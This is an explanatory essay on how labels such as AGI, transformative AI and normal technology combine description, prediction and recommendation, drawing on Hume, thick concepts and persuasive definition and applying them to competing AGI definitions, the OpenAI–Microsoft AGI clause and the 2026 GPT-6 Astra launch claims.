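# How Labels Such as AGI, Transformative AI, Frontier Model and Normal Technology Mix Description with Recommendation

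## How a label can describe and recommend at once

People argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) largely in labels. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most of what people do with their minds, though the term has no agreed definition. "Transformative AI" is defined by how much it affects society. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and "superintelligence" is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The people who write laboratory statements, laws and essays use these labels to name kinds of AI, but also to say what is coming and what somebody ought to do about it, often in a single phrase.

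The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unusually frank about using a label both to describe and to recommend. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They write that the statement "AI is normal technology" is a "description" of AI today, a "prediction" about its foreseeable future and a "prescription" for how people should treat it.

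Each part requires a different kind of support. A descriptive claim is about how things are now, so present evidence can support or refute it. A predictive claim is about what will happen, so testing it has to wait for later events. A normative claim, or prescription, says what is good or what someone should do, and no measurement of AI will settle that by itself. A single phrase can combine these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". The word "can" makes a factual claim, partly about the future, while "should" expresses a value judgment. Someone who hopes that machines will one day run their own affairs could accept the first and reject the second.

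### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose a woman tells her brother that the sky is black, that it will rain by noon and that he should take an umbrella. He can agree about the sky and the rain and still leave the umbrella at home, because he doesn't mind getting wet or because he hates carrying things. Her advice follows only if staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. That assumption is a bridge premise, a value judgement or estimate of an action's drawbacks that takes an argument from a description or prediction to a recommendation. Hardly anyone would state this one, because nearly everyone shares it.

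In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers begin with claims about what "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He thought the change "imperceptible" but of great consequence, and he wanted a reason for it. Scholars still dispute exactly what he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis known as "Hume's Law". Other interpreters think his point is that people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice by feeling approval or disapproval, and cannot acquire them by reasoning alone.

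Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out in 1959 that Hume himself seems to make the inference that, on the dominant reading, he forbids. Hume condemns the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting and self-denial, as vices because they are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, replies that the argument has a second premise, which Hume had nearly stated a little earlier, that all mental qualities harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices. The argument needs this premise to connect the facts about fasting to the verdict on it. With the premise included, the argument is valid and doesn't break Hume's law, because one of its premises is already moral. Qu also thinks that Hume meant to rule out probable inferences from "is" to "ought" as well as strict deductions. This broader version is the one that matters for arguments about AI,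 because hardly any of them are strict deductions.

Hume's Law needed repair as a thesis of logic, because in 1960 Arthur Prior found arguments that seem to break it. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander should be shot. If that either-or sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact. If it doesn't, then it and the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England are both non-moral, yet together they entail that every New Zealander should be shot.

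Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, explains how logicians have dealt with this. His own repair, from 1989, relies on the fact that the inference to the either-or conclusion stays valid if the clause about shooting New Zealanders is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Russell's repair is more general. She counts a set of premises as descriptive if its truth never depends on which possible worlds are ideal, meaning worlds where everything is as it ought to be. She proves that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless that conclusion would stay true whatever one took the ideal to be. Prior's either-or conclusion falls under this exception. Prior's other argument, which concludes that New Zealanders ought to be shot, fails as a counterexample because its premises, taken together, already depend on what is ideal.

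Russell proves a matching barrier for time, "Hume's Second Law", under which no claim about the future follows from claims about the past and present alone. So an argument from what AI is to what AI will be also needs an extra premise, such as that a trend will continue. Pigden points out that nobody thinks claims about the future lack a truth value just because they can't be deduced from the past. By the same reasoning, Hume's Law doesn't support the idea that value claims merely express feelings. Nor is a recommendation wrong just because it needs a bridge premise.

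### Words that judge while they describe

In the umbrella case the description and the advice came in separate clauses, but a single word can hold both. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used "thick" for concepts such as cruel, selfish and courageous, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that he called their application both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Calling an act bad gives very little information about what happened. "Selfish" adds that someone put herself ahead of other people, so a bad act in which nobody did that is not selfish.

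The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has a more exact definition, which Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, quote in full. It has three conditions:

- empirical facts guide the application of the concept;
- the concept "licenses normative inferences", so that a person who applies it may go on to conclude something about what is good or what to do;
- "interests and values guide the extension of the concept", the extension being the set of things that fall under it.

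The last condition is the least obvious, and Risjord and colleagues have a good case for it. In 1989 the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced the term "hypersegregation". They had already separated residential segregation into five dimensions: how unevenly a minority is spread over a city, how little contact it has with the majority, how small an area it occupies, how close it lives to the centre and how tightly its neighbourhoods cluster. A group is hypersegregated if it is highly segregated on four of the five, and "highly" means a score of at least 0.6 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone with census data can do the sum, and the definition never mentions a value. Yet values helped to pick the ingredients. When Massey and Denton marked off closeness to the centre as a form of segregation of its own, they noted that central districts had the oldest and most substandard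 housing. They asked for high scores on most of the dimensions because the harms compound. A definition can be wholly numerical and still thick. (Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" when the definition of one of its variables presupposes a value judgement of this sort.)

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that thick concepts offer a way across Hume's gap between facts and evaluations. If an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she said, then it is rude, simply because of what "rude" means, and to call it rude is to condemn it. The fact then yields a condemnation without a further premise linking the two. The usual reply applies the same reasoning to "lewd": an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way. Plenty of people would accept that the act is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it, and they aren't contradicting themselves. They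 reject the sexual morality that normally comes with the word. Foot's side can answer that the act is lewd even if people refuse to call it that, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open, and much depends on whether the evaluation belongs to the word's meaning or only to the way people ordinarily use it.

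Labels cause the same practical problem on either view. Someone who accepts the facts a label describes but rejects the judgment it carries has no comfortable way to talk about them. She can use the label in scare quotes, or she can avoid it and seem to deny the facts.

### Changing what a word covers

Speakers can also take a word that people already admire or dislike and apply it to something new. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson called this "persuasive definition" in 1938. He distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, its tendency to express or produce beliefs, from its emotive meaning, its tendency to express or produce favorable or unfavorable attitudes. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and leaves the emotive meaning largely unchanged.

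Stevenson's main example, which the French research laboratory ICAR works through in *Definition (4)*, is a conversation about a mutual friend. One speaker lists the friend's defects, including his poor education and lack of literary references, and concludes that he has no culture. The other speaker, who likes the man, points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality and says he has a far deeper culture than many better-educated people. This speaker changes which qualities "culture" refers to but keeps the word's approval, which now applies to the friend. ICAR fairly objects that the first speaker also chose a definition, the traditional one, and used it to exclude the friend. That definition passes for plain truth only because it is older. Likewise, in arguments about AI, someone who defends the established sense of a term can be doing just as much persuading as someone who revises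 it.

A persuasive definition can be crude or respectable. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) quotes a crude example, Aldous Huxley's joke that "true temperance" in the brewers' trade papers means claret with every meal and whisky afterwards. Nobody feels cheated, however, by Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires that the defeated do not hate the victor.

Stevenson also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, which helps explain why quarrels over words go on so long. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when their wishes cannot all be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the example of two medical researchers who agree on which treatment may cure which disease but disagree about which disease should get the limited money. More laboratory results might not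 settle their disagreement. Similarly, the two speakers in the conversation about culture might agree on every fact about their friend's schooling and imagination and still differ over how much to admire him, while appearing to argue about whether he "is" cultured.

### What "smuggling" means

Critics of AI labels sometimes accuse people who use them of presenting a recommendation as a description. *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) explains how a word can have this effect, tracing it to "implicit arguments that an interlocutor may not be aware of". For example, "You are a heretic!" implies the argument that you are a heretic, heretics are bad, and therefore you are bad. The speaker states only the first premise. A listener who protests that his doctrine is orthodox disputes that premise but leaves unchallenged the second, that heretics are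 bad.

Smuggling occurs when a speaker presents a label as a description and a listener who accepts the description goes on to accept a recommendation, while the bridge premise stays unstated, so the listener has no chance to reject it. The speaker need not intend this, and Stevenson allowed that people use persuasive definitions "consciously or unconsciously". Because "smuggling" is itself a loaded word that implies someone is to blame, the charge should apply to particular uses of a label, not to the label itself. Aberdein similarly distinguishes showing that a definition sometimes misleads, which is often easy, from showing that it always does.

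A speaker can leave out a premise without doing anything wrong. Macagno and Walton borrow an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare: "You must do your homework. It is your duty." The missing premise is that one must do one's duty, which parent and child presumably both know. Leaving out a premise does harm when the listener would have disputed it if the speaker had stated it.

Aberdein holds that a persuasive definition is legitimate only if the speaker makes clear which theory it depends on and justifies the new use. Narayanan and Kapoor do well by this standard. They announce the prescription at the start, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they repeat that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". They also offer something like a premise linking the description to the recommendation, which a reader who disagrees can dispute. They estimate that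 drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. This openness answers the charge that they hid a recommendation inside a description, but the word "normal" still affects how people respond. In the guide they concede that it may have caused some readers to misunderstand them, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title. They kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the superintelligence view. A writer in the British magazine Prospect who was "deeply sympathetic" to their argument still found the word worrying.

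Vagueness and multiple meanings are both distinct from smuggling. Aberdein calls words such as "tall" and "red" vague: competent speakers know that the border is blurred and get along fine. "Socialism" and "poetry" have many distinct meanings, and a speaker must settle on one, or on a range of them, to say anything definite. A word can be vague without recommending anything, as "tall" is. Precision does not prevent smuggling, because even a sharp definition, such as the 0.6 threshold for hypersegregation, can have values behind it. Words with many meanings do make smuggling easier, because a listener may accept the label in one sense while the speaker draws a conclusion that depends on another.

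A reader can analyze any label, old or new, by asking what the person using it describes, predicts and recommends, and what bridge premise is missing. In 1962, for example, the United States government called its naval blockade of Cuba a "quarantine". Edward Schiappa, whom Macagno and Walton discuss, treats the word as an implicit argument that the action was a justified treatment and not an act of war. The government was describing American ships stopping vessels on their way to Cuba, predicting that a danger would spread unless someone contained it, and recommending that other governments put up with the measure. The missing premise is that keeping weapons out of Cuba was worth the risk of starting a war.

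## What different definitions of AGI commit their users to

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, in which the physicist Mark Gubrud warned of an arms race. He used it for machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone adopted it. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a book on machines that think broadly rather than only play chess, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same three words.

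In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. He and his colleagues rallied around the name AGI, using it to describe a kind of machine that nobody had built and to openly recommend building one. They had no endpoint in mind. They expected machines to pass human ability at some point and keep improving, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

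AI companies turned AGI into a goal to be reached. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the object of its mission, so the company needed some idea of when it had succeeded. People have since proposed many definitions, and the four below disagree on most points, including whether AGI has already been achieved.

### Four definitions

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares machines with paid workers, so it draws attention to jobs, wages and profits, and to who should get the money. It leaves out anything people do without pay and some of the things people fear most. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but couldn't do an ordinary office job would not be AGI.

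"Most" is also unclear. OpenAI does not specify whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or wages, or whether to include manual work. The total also changes as machines improve. If AI makes bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeeping stops being a large part of what the economy pays for, so AI's mastery of it counts for less. Fortune (2026) recalled the definition as covering "all" economically valuable work instead of "most", which could easily delay the date when AI meets it by years.

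*Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris and including Legg, defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on how wide a range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. Musser shows why both scales are needed by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A general system counts as "emerging" AGI if it is about as good as an unskilled adult, "competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults, "expert" at their 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at their 99th, and "superhuman" if it is better than everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging" and thought that "competent" came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI.

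"Levels of AGI" defines AGI by the mental tasks a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so the definition requires neither mass unemployment nor profit. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone, because people still have to decide how much independence to give a capable machine. This separates description from recommendation about as cleanly as any definition of AGI has. But the paper leaves the list of tasks open, and whoever writes that list will have a large say in which systems qualify.

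In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind many IQ tests, and give each ability 10% of the total score. The ten include reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, but also hearing, speed and the ability to store long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

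Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI as a single percentage in which hearing counts as much as reasoning. The psychological theory behind their definition doesn't determine the weights. They chose equal ones to reward breadth, which is a sensible reason and also a value judgement, so the percentage is less objective than it looks. People who adopt the definition will worry about gaps in a model's abilities, and will probably want to fix its memory next. They will learn little from it about unemployment or weapons, for which Hendrycks and colleagues use other terms, including "replacement AI" and "pandemic AI".

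Under the fourth definition, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, and Agüera y Arcas suggests that a machine that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he tells Musser. This definition requires a system to be general but sets no standard for how well it performs any given task.

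Musser points out that human minds don't work like this. People with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this for humans but answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn much better, whereas today's models need most of the internet. He is judging intelligence by efficiency, which none of the four definitions measures directly. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, partly because "intelligence" is a compliment and arguably a thick concept itself.

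### GPT-6 Astra under the four definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. A week later the AGI Society, an organization of researchers that Goertzel helped to start, compared the model's results with the tests for AGI that people had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", but the figures allow a rough judgment of whether the model meets each of the four definitions.

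| Definition | What a system must show | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | It outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| *Levels of AGI* | It is general, and at least as good as an unskilled adult | Yes, at the lowest level at least |
| *A Definition of AGI* | It matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Not shown, and doubtful because of memory |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | It handles an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, but so did the models of 2023 |

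The most relevant figures for the charter's definition come from tests of practical computer work. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are impressive, but they don't show whether Astra outperforms people who do such work for a living. A commentator at Tech Trenches noted that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. If manual work counts, the case that Astra meets the definition is much weaker, because it has no body.

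Under *Levels of AGI*, Astra is at least "emerging", because weaker models were. It could well be "competent" or better over a wide range of mental tasks. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which the median skilled adult would solve almost none. But the definition requires a model to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and nobody can check this until the tasks are specified.

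Astra's published results mostly come from other tests, so they can't be converted into a score on the Hendrycks battery. But a model that, like GPT-5, scores zero on storing long-term memories cannot score above 90% overall, however well it does at mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself, give some indication of how much memory matters. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Retaining reasoning during a game is much easier than remembering events from a month ago, but it raised the score by 37 points. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

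Under the fourth definition, it is easy to answer yes. The answer would have been the same for any leading model of the previous three years, so this definition doesn't help identify what was new in September 2026.

The AGI Society also raises the question of what counts as "the system." Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Outside experts had not yet examined it when the Society wrote. The proposed proof is evidence of what OpenAI can do with all of its models together, but the disputed claim was about Astra alone. The Society's list also includes more everyday tests, such as one credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that requires a machine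 to go into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee.

### A promise to step aside

The definition of AGI matters more because OpenAI has promised to act when AGI is near. In its charter, OpenAI worries that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

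OpenAI's promise to stop competing is a recommendation with an explicit bridge premise: a rushed race would be bad enough that OpenAI should give up winning to avoid one. It is harder to tell when the promise applies, because that depends on a definition of AGI that people can read in several ways and on OpenAI's own opinion of its rivals' values. Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, told the United States government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. So a company that often talks about safety was forecasting success in about two years. OpenAI went on competing, but "powerful AI" may not be AGI, and OpenAI may not have believed the forecast or trusted Anthropic.

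In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited its promise to step aside as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Three years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement, *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) noted that it no longer included the promise. Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is much weaker, because a company can collaborate with a rival and still try to beat it, and the statement gives no odds or dates to check. Altman promises openness about "when, how, and why" the principles change, but he doesn't mention this change.

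OpenAI did not withdraw the charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. But the old promise applies only if someone else gets close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI has already built AGI, as its president now believes, that condition can never be met.

### The AGI clause

More money depended on the term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as the preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once AGI arrived. The clause presumably reflected a respectable value judgement that something so important should belong to humanity and not to one software company.

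Willison remarks that a contract like that needs a more concrete definition than the charter's. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported the definition in the companies' 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Lawyers can apply a financial threshold, but it is a very strange definition of intelligence. A machine that excelled at selling advertising could meet it, and one that cured cancer might not if the cure were given away. The figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, so the clause in effect ended Microsoft's rights once there was enough money to pay those investors. That may be a fair bargain, but it has very little to do with what the public understood by AGI or with OpenAI's charter. If the two companies had used Agüera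 y Arcas and Norvig's definition instead, Microsoft would have lost its rights in the year it signed.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A great deal depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
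- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The revision still benefited Microsoft. The company kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI came sooner, and became free to pursue AGI on its own. A declaration of AGI would therefore have smaller consequences than before, though still substantial ones. The two companies never published the standard the panel would apply. In February 2026 they announced that the contractual definition and the process for deciding were unchanged.

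Two months later the clause was gone. Microsoft's announcement of the amended agreement, dated April 27, 2026, does not mention AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder both took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and pays no revenue share to OpenAI. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in July that the partners had revised their deal again, but the change he describes, the loss of exclusive access, was already part of the April terms. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed to reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". So as of late 2026, neither company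 gains or loses anything under the agreement when somebody declares AGI.

### September 2026

Greg Brockman closed OpenAI's launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His other remarks were more careful, or perhaps just vaguer. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

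Part of Brockman's claim was a prediction about other people. In remarks quoted by Information Age, he said that in a couple of years we will look back and ask when AGI was created, and that he thinks "it's going to be about this time". Later events could refute that prediction, but only through people's decisions about how to use the word. If OpenAI and its customers go on calling this the AGI era, Brockman will turn out to have been right, partly because he helped establish that usage.

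Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new Microsoft deal and the welcome to the AGI era, and suggests that money explains the timing. This is plausible, because under the October 2025 terms a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have lost its revenue share if the panel had agreed. By September, using the term no longer had that consequence. But OpenAI had also just finished its largest training run, which produced a much better model, so the timing fits an honest change of mind about equally well.

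Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported on September 8 that the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had announced, "AGI has arrived." Huang had made the same announcement in March. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and the idea that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. This is an odd use of the term, since "general" implies competence beyond certain tasks.

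Neither man offered a definition or a test, as the AGI Society complained. Huang praised Astra as the product of more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and added that 400,000 more would soon come online. In August he had stressed the need for more computing power to make more money from AI. The implied advice is to buy processors, which assumes that a technology that has arrived will repay still more spending. That could be true. TechSpot is right that Huang has an interest in people believing it, which is a reason to ask him for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

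Brockman's "welcome" contains no recommendation, but he gave one in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he said that safety, alignment (the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and capability now have to advance together, as equally important requirements. This is good advice, but it depends little on the label "AGI". Someone who thought Astra was nowhere near AGI could accept all of it simply because Astra can now operate almost any software on its own.

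The label "AGI" did not delay Astra's release or restrict access to the model, but a different label did both. OpenAI had designated Astra as the first of its models to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. According to Axios, this means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it saw that Astra could reach the threshold, and it limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. "Critical" is not a neutral word either, but OpenAI tied it to a stated ability and a decision, and people outside the company can argue about both.

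### What laboratory leaders say instead

A year earlier, it had been fashionable to avoid the term. Fortune (2025) traced its "sudden fall from grace" largely to the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which many people saw as a modest improvement after years of large promises. Altman told CNBC that month that AGI was "not a super useful term". But by July 2026 he was using it again, calling AGI very close and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 nearly there, as Long Yue reported for Wallstreetcn.

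Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more consistent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that "AGI" was imprecise and came with too much science fiction and hype, so he wrote "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at many times human speed. This description is far more exact than the charter's, but he also nicknamed the system "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and nicknames spread more widely than definitions. In the 2024 essay, the geniuses' main job was to cure diseases. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asked what a national security adviser should think if such a country suddenly appeared somewhere in the world, and answered that the adviser should be gravely alarmed. His description of the system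 had hardly changed, but calling it a country implies that it could be a friend or an enemy and that governments need a foreign policy toward it. Calling it a very good laboratory instrument would not imply this.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed two alternatives to "AGI". In 2023 he suggested "artificial capable intelligence", with a simple test of whether a system given $100,000 can make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. In November 2025, just after the new agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, he announced that it would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning a superintelligence that remains in people's service. The word "humanist" makes the recommendation obvious, but it also makes failure hard to describe, because a system that stopped serving people would no longer fit the definition.

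In a podcast interview in February 2025, Suleyman's boss, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare that they had reached AGI. The AGI clause was still in force, so Microsoft stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI made that declaration. Unlike Brockman and Huang, Nadella proposed a test of his own, which was the world economy growing at 10% a year. This test doesn't depend on how closely a machine resembles a person. A model could match an educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks's abilities without changing the growth rate, if nobody found a way to use it.

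## Transformative AI and normal technology

Two of the most common labels in the debate, "transformative AI" and "normal technology", describe AI by its effects on the world when people use it, as Nadella's growth test does. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the second sentence of their essay on AI as normal technology that they count even "transformative" technologies such as electricity as normal. Many people nevertheless take the two labels for opposites. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, titled its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people "would like it to be true", and admits to the same wish.

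### A funder's definition

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from a grantmaker that was deciding what to fund. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) began with the questions he asked about any cause, which were how many people it affects, how deeply, and what the most extreme outcome could be. For American policy, the most extreme outcomes had been changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He wanted a larger benchmark for AI, so he looked to the most significant developments in history and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

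Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- it could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition;
- it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages;
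- it is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The jobs condition is much better drafted than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It specifies what to count, and because it fixes the set of tasks as of 2016, bookkeeping still counts after machines make it cheap.

None of the conditions requires a machine to resemble a person. Karnofsky wanted to include systems with uneven abilities, such as one that reads the scientific literature and designs experiments brilliantly but can't do much else. He expected nearly any AGI or superintelligence to be transformative, but not the other way round.

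The definition contains no recommendation. To justify making AI a funding priority, Karnofsky added a prediction that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was moderately confident of that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He wrote that without the prediction, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority. He also needed the premise, which Open Philanthropy called "hits-based giving", that a funder should take unlikely outcomes seriously if they would be enormous. A donor who prefers near-certain benefits could accept both the definition and the prediction and still choose to fund mosquito nets.

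Karnofsky stated all of this openly, but he set the threshold for "transformative AI" at the point where a subject becomes important enough to outrank most others. By Anderson's conditions, that arguably makes it a thick concept, although it contains no obvious praise or blame. Someone who uses the term today is also giving the subject high priority for money and attention, often without mentioning the 10% or the preference for long shots.

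The word "transformative" has also turned out to suggest too small a change. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution" and imagined something of that size. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he meant. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

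### Three sizes of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up confusion over these labels. They preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" and "human-level AI" because they thought the latter two were "poorly defined" and directed concern toward humanlike machines, when less humanlike ones could change society just as much. But they found writers using "transformative" for almost anything. The consulting firm Deloitte had published a report on how AI was "transforming" finance, and the White House had said AI was transforming American life.

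They start from "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would probably kill a great many people. They then distinguish three levels of change by how broad and how extreme it is.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
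| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, usually with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included a middle level partly for tactical reasons. Many researchers believed radical transformation was centuries away or impossible, and the two hoped a lower bar would give those researchers a "more widely acceptable" way to discuss extreme effects. They wanted AI conferences to hold workshops on the subject and funders to award grants for it.

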